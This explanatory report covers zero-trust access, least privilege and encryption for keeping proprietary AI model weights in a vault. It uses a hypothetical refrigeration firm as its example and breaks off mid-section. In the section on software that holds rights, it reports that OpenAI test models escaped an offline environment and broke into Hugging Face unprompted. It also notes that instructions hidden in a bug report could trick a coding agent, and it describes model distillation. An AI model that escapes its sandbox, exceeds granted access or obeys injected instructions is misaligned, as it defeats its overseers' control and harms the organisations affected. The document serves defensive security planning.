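# Zero-trust security for proprietary AI models: vaults, least-privilege access and the protection of trade secrets

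## What a company has to protect in a generative AI model

A generative AI model is a computer program that produces text, images, code or other material on request. A company that has paid to build or adapt one usually wants to sell its use without giving away the model itself. It can try to do this by keeping the model in a vault and admitting very few people. A vault is a closed computing environment that stores the model encrypted and lets people run it but not copy it out. Access follows two rules from computer security. Under zero trust, the system checks every request for access and treats no user, device or network location as safe by default. Under least privilege, each person or program has only the rights its task needs, for only as long as it needs them.

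Orrick's *Protecting Trade Secrets* (2025), a law firm's guide for AI companies, gives the Coca-Cola formula as the classic example of a protected secret. By its account, two people knew the formula, and the only copy was in a vault that could not be opened without a board resolution. A company can sell a drink while keeping its formula locked up, but an AI model has to run on a machine every time a customer sends it a request.

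### How a model works and how customers reach it

Most current models are neural networks, long chains of simple calculations whose results depend on a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Before training, the weights are more or less random and the network produces nonsense. To train a language model, the developer's software has the network predict the next word in a passage of text, compares the prediction with the actual word, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. After enough repetitions, the weights encode grammar, facts and a good deal of skill, none of which anyone wrote in by hand.

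Pre-training, the first round of training, is expensive. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes runs of weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, narrower set of examples, such as radiology images or one company's correspondence. It costs far less, and a company can fine-tune a model that someone else pre-trained. Some developers make this easy by releasing open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download.

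Inference means running a trained model to produce an answer. The machine loads the weights, passes the request through them and returns the result without changing the weights. *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on hiding models in the memory of graphics chips, contrasts training, which tends to run on tightly controlled, purpose-built clusters, with inference, which is spread across rented chips and shared data centres where the same weights stay in place for millions of requests.

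Customers of a closed model never handle the weights. They send text to the model and receive text back, either by typing into an application or by having their own software send requests through an application programming interface (API), a set of rules for how one program makes requests of another. The owner usually also writes a system prompt, which is a standing set of instructions for the model's tone, rules and task. The serving software sends this prompt to the model along with the user's request. Users do not see it, as the law firm Troutman (2025) notes.

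An imaginary firm of 400 people repairs supermarket refrigeration. It downloads an open-weight model with 8 billion weights, and three of its engineers fine-tune the model on fifteen years of the firm's repair records. The fine-tuned model diagnoses faults from a technician's description better than any general chatbot. The firm runs it on machines rented from a cloud provider. Its technicians use the model through a phone app, and independent contractors pay for access through an API.

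Microsoft describes the models on its cloud as ordinary software in a virtual machine, a simulated computer inside a larger one, and says that a model a customer fine-tunes stays in that customer's own section of the cloud. The refrigeration firm still has a developer's duties even though someone else pre-trained the model. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a European standard, counts a business that adapts a model as a developer. Under its provisions, the firm would keep an inventory of its AI assets, protect confidential weights and data proportionately, and fine-tune the model in a separate environment with least-privilege access.

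### What may be secret, and what a thief gains

A company has to protect more than the model itself. *Can You Keep (An AI) Secret?* (Gatto, 2026) lists curated data, weights, architectures, training and fine-tuning methods and their numerical settings as possible trade secrets (broadly, information that is valuable because its owner keeps it secret). The law firm Steptoe also counts system prompts among the "crown jewels". The main assets of the refrigeration firm and a leading laboratory compare as follows.

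| Asset | Where it sits | How large it is | What a thief gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Storage, backups and the memory of every machine that runs the model | 16 gigabytes at the firm; terabytes at a laboratory | A working model, at once |
| Training and serving code | Code repositories, engineers' laptops, rented servers | From a few files to tens of thousands of lines | Saved engineering time, and clues to the owner's methods |
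| Algorithmic insights (techniques and design know-how) | Code, documents, chat messages, people's heads | From one sentence to a whole training pipeline | The ability to build better models, given chips, data and skilled staff |
| Training data | Company databases and the training environment | A few gigabytes at the firm; terabytes at a laboratory | The means to train a rival model, plus whatever the records themselves disclose |
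| System prompt | Serving software, and the input to each request | A few lines to some pages | The product's instructions, ready to paste into another model |

Weights get the most attention because they contain the results of everything else the developer paid for. RAND (2024), a research organisation, cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Reproducing such weights takes chips, data and techniques, but someone who has copied them needs only the model's architecture and computing power for inference. The architecture is the plan of how the network's calculations connect, and a thief might infer it from the structure of the weights. RAND at the time put the cost of inference at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (words or pieces of words). The owner cannot monitor the stolen copy. As *AI Security Priorities*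 (2026) points out, many safeguards against misuse are in the weights, so a thief could remove them and redistribute the altered model.

The larger a model's weights file, the harder it is to steal. Its size is the number of weights multiplied by the bytes each one takes up. At two bytes each, the refrigeration firm's 8 billion weights fill 16 gigabytes, and a trillion weights fill 2 terabytes. Over a one-gigabit-per-second connection, copying the smaller model takes about two minutes and the larger one about four and a half hours. RAND counts the size of frontier models as an advantage for the defender, since such a large transfer is easier to notice and stop. The refrigeration firm lacks this advantage because its model fits on a cheap memory stick. The secret part may be even smaller, because the original 8 billion weights are public and engineers often leave them unchanged and train a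 small add-on instead. If the add-on has one weight for every 200 in the model, it takes up 80 megabytes. A rival who obtained that file could download the public model, attach the add-on and have the firm's product the same afternoon.

Algorithmic insights are harder to locate. Suppose the engineers discovered that the model improves most when they leave out every repair that a second technician later had to redo. That rule is short enough to remember, so an engineer could take it to another employer without copying a file, and it would work on later models too. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026) points out that a stolen weight file can be used immediately, while a stolen insight is useful only to someone with the computing power, data and talent to apply it, but can remain useful for several generations of models. The architecture partly belongs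 in this category too. RAND judged it harder to guard than the weights, because an engineer can memorize it and many more employees need to know it.

Laboratories scrape much of their training data from public sources or buy it from commercial suppliers, so rivals can often get something similar. The refrigeration firm's repair records, by contrast, exist nowhere else. If the firm lost the weights but kept the records, it could fine-tune a newer model in a few weeks, and a rival who obtained the records could do the same. For such a firm, the data may well be worth more than the model. Under the ETSI standard, non-public training data should be present only in training and development environments, which keeps it off the machines that answer customers.

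Some of what makes a product good is visible to its users and so cannot be secret. Gatto's rule of thumb is that anything a deployed system exposes to its users is typically not a trade secret, while whatever stays "under the hood" may be. Every contractor who pays for access to the refrigeration firm's application can see its layout and learn what kinds of question it answers well.

### Three ways to lose a model

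The most obvious risk is that someone copies the model file. An intruder may break into the storage, an employee may download the weights, or the firm may leave a backup where outsiders can reach it. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, of an irreversible leak of one of the most capable models of its time: Meta's language model in 2023, and a model from the French company Mistral that came to light in early 2024. The owner of a leaked model keeps its own copy but loses exclusive use of the model and cannot recall the copies that strangers have made.

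Know-how can leak without anyone taking the weights. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* reports that in 2023 a hacker with no known ties to a foreign government got into OpenAI's internal communications and obtained information about how its researchers design their models. Know-how can also leak in conversation, as when one of the refrigeration engineers explains the rule about repeated repairs to a friend at another company.

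The remaining route requires only the model's answers. In distillation, a developer trains one model on the outputs of another to give it similar abilities. A contractor with API access could send the refrigeration model 50,000 fault descriptions, save the diagnoses and fine-tune the same public model on the pairs. Each request would look like ordinary paid use. Leading AI companies' models are already being distilled on a large scale. Toner (2026) told the US Senate that there was strong evidence that Chinese AI companies distil American models to advance their own research. According to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026), three US security agencies accused six China-based firms in September 2026 of distilling Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. Answers can also reveal specific hidden parts, such as the system prompt or some of the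 weights. Recovering these is called extraction, and it differs from distillation in that it obtains part of the original rather than an imitation.

### The proposal as an argument

Lawyers who advise AI companies already recommend most of the scheme. Ghiam and Pauling (2025), in *A Practical Guide to Protecting AI Models with Trade Secrets*, tell owners to identify which aspects of a model they can protect, store them encrypted, limit access to staff who need it for their jobs, and monitor use. Fenwick's *Protecting Trade Secrets in the AI Sector* recommends least privilege by name, and Stradling's *The Data Defense Dilemma* recommends a zero-trust architecture for all AI assets. IPWatchdog's *Trade Secrets and AI Systems* (2024) is stricter. Where practicable, employees would modify the system only at dedicated terminals with no internet connection, and the company would forbid external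 drives and consider banning phones from the room.

This advice is based on the claim that keeping the model in a vault and limiting access to a few users will preserve its value. That claim depends on six premises.

1. **The value lies in something that the company can store.** For the refrigeration firm this means the weights, the repair records, the code and the system prompt, as opposed to what its engineers know.
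2. **Only those with access rights can reach it.** Intruders, other tenants of the rented cloud and the cloud provider's own staff all stay out.
3. **The people with access will neither take it nor lose it.** The three engineers do not leave with the add-on file, and nobody tricks them out of their passwords.
4. **Using the model reveals too little to rebuild it.** Contractors can send questions all year without collecting enough answers to train a substitute.
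5. **The law helps when the barriers fail.** If a rival turns up with the model, a court will recognise it as the firm's secret and order a remedy that is worth having.
6. **The secret stays valuable long enough to repay the cost.** The model keeps its lead over what competitors can download or build for long enough to justify the vault, the checks and the slower work.

If the model's value does not lie in something that can be stored, there is nothing to put in the vault, and the other premises hardly matter. Premises 2, 3 and 4 concern outsiders, insiders and customers respectively, and all three must hold to keep the secret, because a rival needs only one way in. The legal premise is a fallback if one of them fails. The premise about time concerns whether the vault is worth its price. Even a vault that works perfectly could be a bad purchase if a free model released next spring diagnoses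 refrigeration faults just as well.

Each of the six premises can hold in some cases and fail in others. Premise 2 may hold against a careless competitor but fail against a foreign intelligence service. Premise 3 may hold for a 2-terabyte file but fail for a sentence about repeated repairs. To know how much protection its vault provides, a company therefore has to test the premises separately for each asset and each kind of person who might want it.

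## Zero trust and least privilege: deciding each request for access

Premise 2, that only people with access rights can reach the model, requires a way to identify those people each time someone requests access. Companies have traditionally relied on a firewall at the edge of their network to keep strangers out. Anyone who had logged in from the office could reach a broad range of files and machines, and so could an intruder who got past the firewall. Security specialists call an intruder's movement from one machine to the next inside the network "lateral movement".

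Rose, Borchert and colleagues (2020), in *Zero Trust Architecture*, start from the assumption that an attacker is already inside. Their document comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and later American guidance builds on it. It defines zero trust as a collection of ideas for making accurate, least-privilege decisions about each request for access, on a network that the defender regards as compromised. It sets out seven tenets as an ideal, and concedes that a company may not achieve all of them in pure form:

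1. Every source of data and every computing service is a resource to protect.
2. All communication is secure wherever it takes place, and being on the office network earns a device no trust.
3. Access lasts for one session and carries the fewest rights the task needs. Access to one resource does not open another.
4. A dynamic policy determines access, taking into account who is asking, with what software and device, and in what circumstances.
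5. The company monitors the condition of all its devices and takes none of them on trust.
6. The system checks identity and permission before it allows access, and keeps checking during the session.
7. The company collects as much information as it can about its devices, traffic and requests, and uses it to improve its security.

### Where the two ideas came from

Little of this was new in 2020. The US Department of Defense had already published a strategy, "black core", that moved security from the perimeter to the individual transaction. In 2004 the Jericho Forum, a group of corporate security chiefs, publicised what it called de-perimeterization, arguing that companies should stop inferring trust from network location and relying on a single fixed defence around a large network. John Kindervag, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, later coined the term "zero trust". *Zero Trust for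 AI Systems* (2026), a proposal for extending the approach to machine learning, dates his work to 2010.

Least privilege is much older than zero trust. In 1975 Saltzer and Schroeder included it among eight principles for designing protection into computers, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. They recommended it mainly because it limits the damage from an accident or error. It also shortens an investigation, since fewer programs could have misused any given privilege. Another of their principles, complete mediation, calls for a check on every access to every object. They were wary of reusing an earlier check to save time, because a person's rights may have changed since.

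Complete mediation already covers most of what zero trust requires. But Saltzer and Schroeder were writing about many people sharing one computer, where a single supervising program could control every request. The refrigeration firm has laptops, phones, a rented cloud and contractors it has never met. No single machine receives all their requests, so the firm has to build gates and make sure every route to the model passes through one.

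### Perimeters, air gaps and trust

A company can keep its firewall when it adopts zero trust. Rose and colleagues expect most companies to run a mixture of perimeter security and zero trust, and the US National Security Agency's *Zero Trust Implementation Guideline Primer* (2026) describes zero trust as an addition to perimeter security. Being inside the perimeter no longer gives a user easier access, so an engineer in the office faces the same checks as one in a hotel.

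An air gap means that the machine holding the model has no network connection, so people have to walk up to it. The stricter legal advice, to let employees modify the model only at offline terminals, comes close to this. Rose and colleagues consider a similar arrangement, in which a resource has no network access and people use it only from a connected terminal. They judge it disproportionately restrictive in most cases because it could stop people from doing their work. The refrigeration firm could keep a spare copy of its weights on a disconnected drive in a safe, but the copy that technicians query from supermarkets has to be on a network. An air gap also does not limit what each person may do once they are in the room.

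NIST's *Glossary* says that under zero trust, trust "is never granted implicitly but must be continually evaluated". Someone who passes the checks gets access. Despite the name, the company still trusts its engineers within limits, the maker of its processors, and whoever writes the access rules. Rose and colleagues say that a company can reduce the uncertainty in access decisions but cannot eliminate it.

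### One request, from laptop to log

Suppose Dana, one of the refrigeration firm's three engineers, wants to load the fine-tuned model on a test machine in the rented cloud. The model keeps diagnosing a compressor fault when the real problem is a worn door seal, and she wants to find out why. It is Tuesday morning and she is working from home.

A program on her laptop, the device agent, forwards the request to the policy decision point, which has two parts. The policy engine decides whether to grant, deny or revoke access, and the policy administrator turns that decision into commands.

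The engine first establishes who is asking. The firm's identity system holds a record of Dana's account, role and certificates, and she proves that the account is hers with a password and a small hardware key. The engine also checks the laptop she is using. A monitoring system reports whether the laptop has the latest security patches, whether anyone has altered its approved software, and whether it has known vulnerabilities. The laptop also presents its own credential, because Dana's password doesn't identify the device. Finally, the engine looks up the minimum conditions for loading this model and checks a feed of current threats.

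Rose and colleagues call the procedure that combines these inputs the trust algorithm, and describe two main types. A criteria-based algorithm has a list of conditions and grants access only if the request meets all of them. A score-based algorithm adds up weighted marks and compares the total with a threshold. The firm might, for example, mark identity (I), device (D) and behaviour (B) from 0 to 1 and compute

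score = 0.4 × I + 0.3 × D + 0.3 × B

with a threshold of 0.8. Dana, on a healthy laptop and at a usual hour, gets 1, 1 and 0.9, for a score of 0.97. A request in her name at three in the morning, from an unfamiliar country and an unpatched laptop, might get 1, 0.5 and 0.2. That makes 0.61, and the engine refuses.

Suppose a thief has her password, hardware key and well-maintained laptop, but behaves oddly enough to earn only 0.4 for behaviour. The overall score is 0.82 and the thief gets in, because full marks for identity and device make up for the strange behaviour. Rose and colleagues favour scores that account for recent behaviour because they adapt to changing circumstances faster than fixed rules. That suits a large organisation with thousands of resources. For one model and three engineers, a short list of conditions that must all hold is easier to check and harder to exploit, and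 the firm could reserve scoring for ordinary queries.

Dana's request meets the conditions. The policy administrator creates a credential for this session and instructs the policy enforcement point, a gate directly in front of the test machine, to open a channel between that machine and her laptop. These instructions travel on a separate control network that ordinary devices cannot reach. The test machine accepts connections only through the gate. Its serving software fetches the encrypted weights and, after a further check, the key that decrypts them. Dana can then type fault descriptions and read the model's diagnoses in a window, but the 16 gigabytes of weights never reach her laptop.

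Her session ends when she closes it, when its time runs out, when she fails a repeat identity check, or when a security alert leads the policy administrator to cut the connection. The engine logs both approvals and refusals. Refusals deserve as much attention as approvals, because six failed attempts to load the model on a Sunday night may be the first sign that someone has Dana's password. It may also be that a badly written rule has locked Dana out. Rose and colleagues warn of an initial tuning phase in which the system refuses requests it should approve.

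### The implicit trust zone

Rose and colleagues call the area behind an access checkpoint the implicit trust zone. They compare it to an airport boarding area, where passengers who have gone through security mix with airport employees and aircraft crew. Everyone there is trusted because they passed the checkpoint, which has no further control over what they do. The zone should therefore be as small as possible, which means putting the checkpoint as close as possible to the resource it protects.

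If the refrigeration firm checked access only at the login to its cloud account, an engineer admitted to read error logs could also reach the model weights, last month's backup and the repair records. A separate check on each resource would limit the engineer to the error logs.

Gates take money and effort, so companies often put one in front of a whole group of machines. Rose and colleagues say this is useful for older systems that cannot have their own gates. But the gate may not protect each machine individually, and users may see resources they have no right to use.

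Even with a gate directly in front of it, the test machine is still a small implicit trust zone, because its operating system, its serving software and anyone who can tamper with the hardware are behind the gate. Access control cannot stop a cloud provider's employee from reading the machine's memory. A company that worries about this needs encryption that also protects the model while it is running.

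### Who may do what with the model

So far the policy engine has dealt with one right, to load the model. A company needs to distinguish several more:

- **Query:** send the model a request and receive its answer.
- **Run:** start or stop the model on an approved machine.
- **Fine-tune:** start a training job that produces a new version inside the vault.
- **Read weights:** see the numbers themselves in unencrypted form.
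- **Copy weights:** write them to a place outside the vault.
- **Change policy:** edit the rules that the policy engine applies.
- **Hold keys:** control the keys that decrypt the model.

The refrigeration firm might distribute these rights as follows.

| Subject | Query | Run | Fine-tune | Read weights | Copy weights | Change policy | Hold keys |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contractor | Up to a daily cap | No | No | No | No | No | No |
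| Technician | Yes | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| Engineer | Yes | Four hours at a time | One approved job at a time | No | May ask; two others must approve | No | No |
| Serving software | No | Yes | No | In memory only | No | No | Uses one while running |
| Fine-tuning job | No | Yes | Until the job ends | In memory only | No | No | Uses one while running |
| AI coding agent | Test machine only | No | No | No | No | No | No |
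| Security administrator | No | No | No | No | No | Proposes; a second person approves | No |
| Key custodian | No | No | No | No | No | No | Yes |

Most of the cells in the table are "No", and the system should also assume "No" for any subject or right the table leaves out. Saltzer and Schroeder recommended this default because it makes mistakes easier to notice. A mistake in a list of permissions tends to keep out someone who should get in, and that person complains, whereas a mistake in a list of prohibitions tends to admit someone who should be kept out, and nobody may notice.

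Rose and colleagues caution that a company should assign privileges to individuals, rather than grant them simply because someone fits a role. If one of the three engineers works only on the phone app, she doesn't need to start fine-tuning jobs, whatever her job title. The table therefore shows the most access that anyone in each role may have.

### Why running and copying must be separate rights

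The engineers can run the model but cannot read or copy its weights. Ordinary file permissions do not make this distinction. A program has to read the model file to load it, and it can then write a copy somewhere else. If the firm gives Dana permission to read the storage folder, she can run the model, but she can also download all 16 gigabytes to her laptop and copy them to a memory stick.

The solution is to give the permission to a program instead of a person. The serving software can read the weights, and Dana can start the software, stop it or send it a question. Saltzer and Schroeder called this a protected subsystem, a set of procedures that alone can access certain data and that outsiders can call only at designated entry points. They also described systems designed to control information after its release to someone, and found that such systems were rare and their mechanisms incomplete.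 A company is better off never releasing the weights to a person.

The arrangement works only if the entry points are narrow. Engineers often ask for a command line on the machine where the model runs so that they can find faults faster. With that command line, Dana could start her own program, have it read the serving software's memory, and send the contents anywhere the machine can connect to. This would let her copy the model, although the table still gives her only the right to run it.

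Fine-tuning is harder to contain. The engineer normally writes the training code, which has to read and change the weights, so a few extra lines could save a second copy of them. The firm can have another engineer review the code before the job starts, and can run the job on a machine that can write only to the vault's own storage. Neither measure is perfect, because the secret part of the model may be an 80-megabyte add-on, small enough to hide among the progress reports and charts that a training job is allowed to send back.

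The firm will sometimes, perhaps once a year, have a good reason to copy the weights out, such as a move to another cloud provider. Nobody needs permanent permission to do this, so the table gives the engineers only the right to request it.

### Rights that expire and decisions that take two people

An access right is a risk even when its holder isn't using it. If all three engineers could run the model at any time, a stolen login would be enough to load it for a total of 26,280 hours a year (3 × 8,760). If each engineer instead requested the right twice a week and received it for four hours each time, the total would fall to 1,248 hours (3 × 2 × 4 × 52), less than 5 per cent as many. A thief could still request the right in an engineer's name, but would have to pass the checks again and would leave another entry in the log.

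Expiry causes trouble when a task outlasts the grant. A fine-tuning job may run for nine hours, and stopping it after four would waste the work. Saltzer and Schroeder described the same dilemma in 1975. If an owner withdraws access while someone is using a file, cutting them off immediately may be severely disruptive, but letting them finish may expose what the owner wanted to protect. One solution is to give the job its own identity. Dana's right to start jobs expires after four hours, while the job keeps the narrower rights it needs until it finishes.

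The firm can require two people to approve the most dangerous actions. Saltzer and Schroeder called this separation of privilege and compared it to a bank's safe-deposit box, which takes two keys to open. If different people keep the keys, no single accident, deception or breach of trust is enough to open the box. If an attacker has a 5 per cent chance of taking over any one approver's account in a given year, the chance of taking over two particular accounts is 0.25 per cent, provided the two events are independent. They often aren't independent. For example, if one administrator can reset both approvers' passwords, an attacker who controls the administrator's account can take over both approvers' accounts.

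The second person must also check what they are approving. In a team of three, an engineer may approve a colleague's request without checking it because refusing would be awkward or because she wants the same favour later. A manager outside the team is under less of this pressure but may not understand the request. The firm could require approval from both a teammate and an outside manager before any copy of the weights leaves the vault.

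Separation of duties divides standing rights so that no one person holds a dangerous combination. The security administrator in the table can propose changes to the rules but cannot run the model. The key custodian, perhaps the finance director, holds keys to files that she has no right to open. The logs should be controlled by someone whose actions they do not record. This is hard for small companies because they have too few people. At the refrigeration firm, the person who writes the access rules may well have set up the cloud account too, and its master login can override every other rule. The firm should lock that login away, require two people to use it, and set an alert for every use.

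These checks take time, and people who find security tiresome work around it. Saltzer and Schroeder included ease of use among their eight principles for this reason. An engineer who waits half an hour for each approval will be tempted to keep an unofficial copy of the model somewhere convenient, where no requests are checked.

### Software that holds rights

In the firm's table, only programs have permission to read the weights. A program with rights normally has a service account, an identity that belongs to software rather than a person. The serving software cannot tap a hardware key to prove its identity, so it usually presents a certificate or an API key, a long secret string that works like a password. Rose and colleagues warn that this check can be weaker than the one a human has to pass, and that an attacker who obtains the credentials can impersonate the software. A three-year-old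 API key left in a configuration file may be more useful to a thief than Dana's laptop. The firm can reduce the risk by replacing such keys every few hours and accepting each one only from the machine it belongs to.

An AI agent is a program in which an AI model chooses the next step and carries it out with software tools, for example by searching code, editing it and running tests. If Dana starts a coding agent on her laptop, it may well run under her login. The enforcement point then treats the agent's requests as Dana's, so the agent has all her rights and the log does not show which of them acted. The agent should have its own identity, which has fewer rights than Dana's and expires when the task ends. It also should not count as one of the two people who approve a copy of the weights.

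Rose and colleagues warned in 2020 that an attacker who can interact with a software agent might trick it into a task that the attacker has no right to perform. A coding agent reads whatever engineers give it, so a contractor could trick it by hiding instructions in a bug report.

In 2026, AI agents exceeded their limits without any attacker tricking them. Perrigo (2026) reports in *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* that in July, OpenAI models in an internal test got out of an offline test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts a large public repository of AI models. OpenAI's employees had not directed this and did not know about it for several days. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the company's findings and the steps it is taking on security, monitoring and alignment. SC Media UK's *OpenAI-Hugging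 Face* also discusses a similar case at Anthropic that year.

Nealon, in *Protecting Trade Secrets When AI Agents Go Rogue*, argues that companies with trade secrets should carefully examine both the permissions and the technical limitations of their agents, because guidance from the courts on who is liable in such cases is uncertain. An instruction to leave the weights alone works only as long as the agent follows it, whereas a service account with no right to read the weights does not depend on the agent's cooperation. Likewise, a test environment protected only by the wall around it relies on perimeter security. If the vault has its own access checks, an agent that escapes without vault credentials still faces the same checks as any outsider, whether it escaped from this company or another.

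### Where the gates fail

Rose and colleagues devote a chapter to threats against zero trust itself. The most serious for a small firm is that all access decisions go through the policy engine and the policy administrator, so whoever controls those two components controls everything behind them. An administrator who can edit the rules may make unapproved changes or mistakes. An attacker who takes over the policy administrator can open a channel for a device that the engine would have refused. Rose and colleagues recommend careful configuration and monitoring, with every change logged and audited, though this helps only if someone reads the log.

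An outage of the policy components is a threat too. If an attacker floods them with traffic, or the cloud provider accidentally takes them offline, nobody can get access. During a July heatwave, with freezers failing at dozens of supermarkets, the refrigeration firm's managers would be under strong pressure to switch the checks off. A bypass that let known technicians query the model would be tolerable for an afternoon, but one that exposed the weights would not. This is another reason to have separate gates for queries and for the weights.

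Zero trust limits what a thief can do with a stolen login, because the login opens only what its owner could open. Rose and colleagues conclude that attackers will go after the accounts that have access to what they want. At the refrigeration firm, an attacker who knows the rules would have five people to target with phishing emails: three engineers, one security administrator and one key custodian. Rose and colleagues therefore want the most restrictive access for stored access policies, such as the firm's table of rights, which would show an attacker which accounts to attack.

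An attacker with valid credentials and a company laptop, or a dishonest employee, can still do whatever the account allows. The main defence against this is a trust algorithm that takes the user's history into account, which Rose and colleagues call contextual. In their example, a personnel officer normally opens 20 to 30 employee records a day, and the system sends an alert if she asks for more than 100. The same method would protect the refrigeration firm's repair records well, since a thief would want tens of thousands of them and an engineer rarely needs more than a few dozen in a day. It protects the weights much less, because one successful request for a single file is enough to take them all. An alarm would then come too late, so the company has to rely on withholding the right to copy them.

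Monitoring is also limited because much of the traffic on a company's network, possibly most of it, is encrypted or otherwise unreadable to the monitoring tools. The firm can still record where data goes, when, and how much. A transfer of 16 gigabytes to an unknown address would stand out, but the 80-megabyte add-on, about the size of a short video, may not.

The firm has less control over customers. The seven tenets cover an organisation's own work and its work with partners. They do not directly apply to anonymous public services, and Rose and colleagues say that a company can impose only limited rules even on registered customers. The refrigeration firm can require its contractors to use strong passwords and a second proof of identity, but it cannot insist that their phones have the latest patches. It can look for odd patterns, such as a sudden rise in requests from unfamiliar software,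 which may indicate an automated attack. But a contractor who sends ordinary-looking questions all year and saves the answers is using the right to query as the firm granted it.

Rose and colleagues support their case with reasoning and examples, but do not measure how many thefts zero trust prevents. They list how attackers will respond to it as an open research area.

### Newer guidance, and the gap for AI models

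Since 2020, official guidance has mostly been about putting zero trust into practice. NIST's *Implementing a Zero Trust Architecture* describes example systems that the agency built with 24 collaborators and that any organisation may adopt. The NSA's primer is for the US military, its contractors and the operators of national security systems. It arranges 152 activities from the Department of Defense's zero trust strategy into five phases. The first three phases, Discovery, Phase One and Phase Two, contain 91 activities and bring an organisation to what the department calls the target level. These activities include denying users and devices access by default, moving administrators to a dedicated system for privileged accounts, and monitoring activity on files. The NSA released the guidelines for Phase One and Phase Two on 30 January 2026 (NSA, 2026). It had not yet published guidelines for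 the two advanced phases when it gathered the series on a single web page in May (NSA, 2026).

*Zero Trust for AI Systems* points out that the 2020 NIST document does not mention model files, the origin of training data or attacks on a running model, and that the NSA's guidelines do not treat a model as a separate thing to protect. The paper proposes four layers, each with its own enforcement points and audit records. At the refrigeration firm, the data layer would control who can add to or read the repair records. The model supply chain layer would check that the open-weight model the engineers downloaded is the one its developer released. The pipeline layer would cover fine-tuning jobs, and the inference layer would cover queries from technicians and contractors. The paper also criticises the habit of verifying a model's digital signature only once, since someone could alter the file afterwards.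 It illustrates the design with a scenario but has no results from a working system.

A firm of 400 people will not carry out all 91 activities, and *Zero Trust for AI Systems* does not call for every organisation to adopt every control. It recommends starting with the threats that matter most, given how critical and exposed the system is and how much the model is worth. The NSA's Discovery phase is a sensible place to begin because its 14 activities identify what data, applications, devices, users and service accounts exist. At the refrigeration firm this might take a week, and it could well turn up a backup of the weights in a shared folder that all 400 employees can read.

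## Keeping the model in a vault while still running it

A backup of the weights in a folder that 400 employees can read does little harm if the backup is encrypted and the key is stored somewhere else. Encryption turns the file into data that looks random, and only someone with the key can reverse it. The copy of the model that technicians use is harder to protect, because the processor has to read the weights to calculate with them. The refrigeration firm therefore has to protect its weights in storage (at rest), while moving between machines (in transit) and in memory during inference (in use).

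### At rest: a key for the weights and a key for the key

Companies usually protect large secret files with envelope encryption. Software generates a random data key, typically 256 bits long, and encrypts the weights with it. A master key then encrypts the data key. The company can store the encrypted data key beside the encrypted weights, since neither can be decrypted without the master key.

The master key stays inside a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that encrypts and decrypts on request but never outputs the key. A firm of 400 people is unlikely to buy one, but cloud providers rent out access through a key management service. When the serving software needs the weights, it sends the encrypted data key to this service. The service checks that the software is allowed to use the master key, then decrypts the data key and returns it. The software then uses the data key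 to decrypt the 16 gigabytes of weights itself.

With two keys, only the 32-byte data key has to pass through the module, which is far too slow to handle the whole file. The firm can replace the master key every year without re-encrypting the model. It can also give each version of the model its own data key, so that a leaked data key opens only that version. If the firm destroys the master key, deliberately or by accident, every backup that depends on it becomes unreadable, including forgotten ones.

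Anyone the service allows to unlock the data key can decrypt the weights without copying the master key, so the rules on who may approve a key release matter as much as the hardware. The weights are also exposed if someone forgets to encrypt a copy. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by the AI security company Pattern Labs and the AI developer Anthropic, covers only inference and warns that insecure backups may defeat the whole arrangement. Fine-tuning jobs are a likely source of unencrypted copies, because they save intermediate versions of the model every few hours in case the job crashes.

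### In transit: encrypted channels

Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol behind secure websites, usually protects the weights as they move from storage to the machine that runs them. The two machines agree on a temporary key, encrypt everything they send and detect any changes made in transit. A certificate proves the identity of the receiving machine. Inside a vault, the sending machine should present one too, so that each machine can verify the other.

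The file can also be shipped encrypted. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* proposes packing proprietary weights into an encrypted container image, the standard package for cloud software. Anyone who intercepts the image, or copies it from the server where it is stored, gets only scrambled data. The receiving machine still needs the data key, so the owner has to decide whether to trust that machine with it.

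### In use: why the processor has to see the weights

To answer a question, the machine multiplies numbers from the request by the weights and adds up the results, billions of times. If a weight is 0.3 and the input is 2, the processor has to produce 0.6, which it cannot do if ordinary encryption has scrambled the 0.3. Homomorphic encryption, a family of methods for calculating on encrypted numbers, solves this problem in principle, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic judge that it is not yet mature enough for the scale and speed of AI inference.

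So the weights have to be readable somewhere, and on an ordinary rented machine many people can read them. The provider's hypervisor, the program that runs the virtual machines on a physical computer, can inspect the memory of each one, and so can any employee or intruder who controls the hypervisor.

A trusted execution environment is a hardware-protected area of a processor that is meant to block outside access. The processor encrypts the area's memory with keys that the hypervisor never has, and it switches off the debugging functions that would let an outsider watch the program run. It can also issue an attestation, a signed proof of which software is running in the area. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine this way, creating what is called a confidential virtual machine.

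Large models run on graphics chips (GPUs), which are separate from the main processor, so the protection has to cover them too. The H100 was NVIDIA's first GPU to offer this protection on a large scale. According to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), it encrypts data travelling to and from the main processor but not its own memory or the direct NVLink connections between GPUs. The next generation, Blackwell, adds encryption for both. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes weights on these chips as protected throughout, whether in the main processor, in GPU memory or on the connections between them.

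The GPU still depends on the main processor. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security review of NVIDIA's design, notes that the confidential virtual machine holds all the sensitive code and data before passing them to the GPU, and has full rights to configure the GPU. Anyone who breaks into the confidential virtual machine can therefore access the weights, however well the GPU encrypts its memory. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe an alternative in which only the accelerator can use the key and the main processor forwards data it cannot read. The model's owner would then not have to trust the main processor.

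### From attestation to a running model

NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* sets out how a machine earns the key. At the refrigeration firm, the sequence would run as follows:

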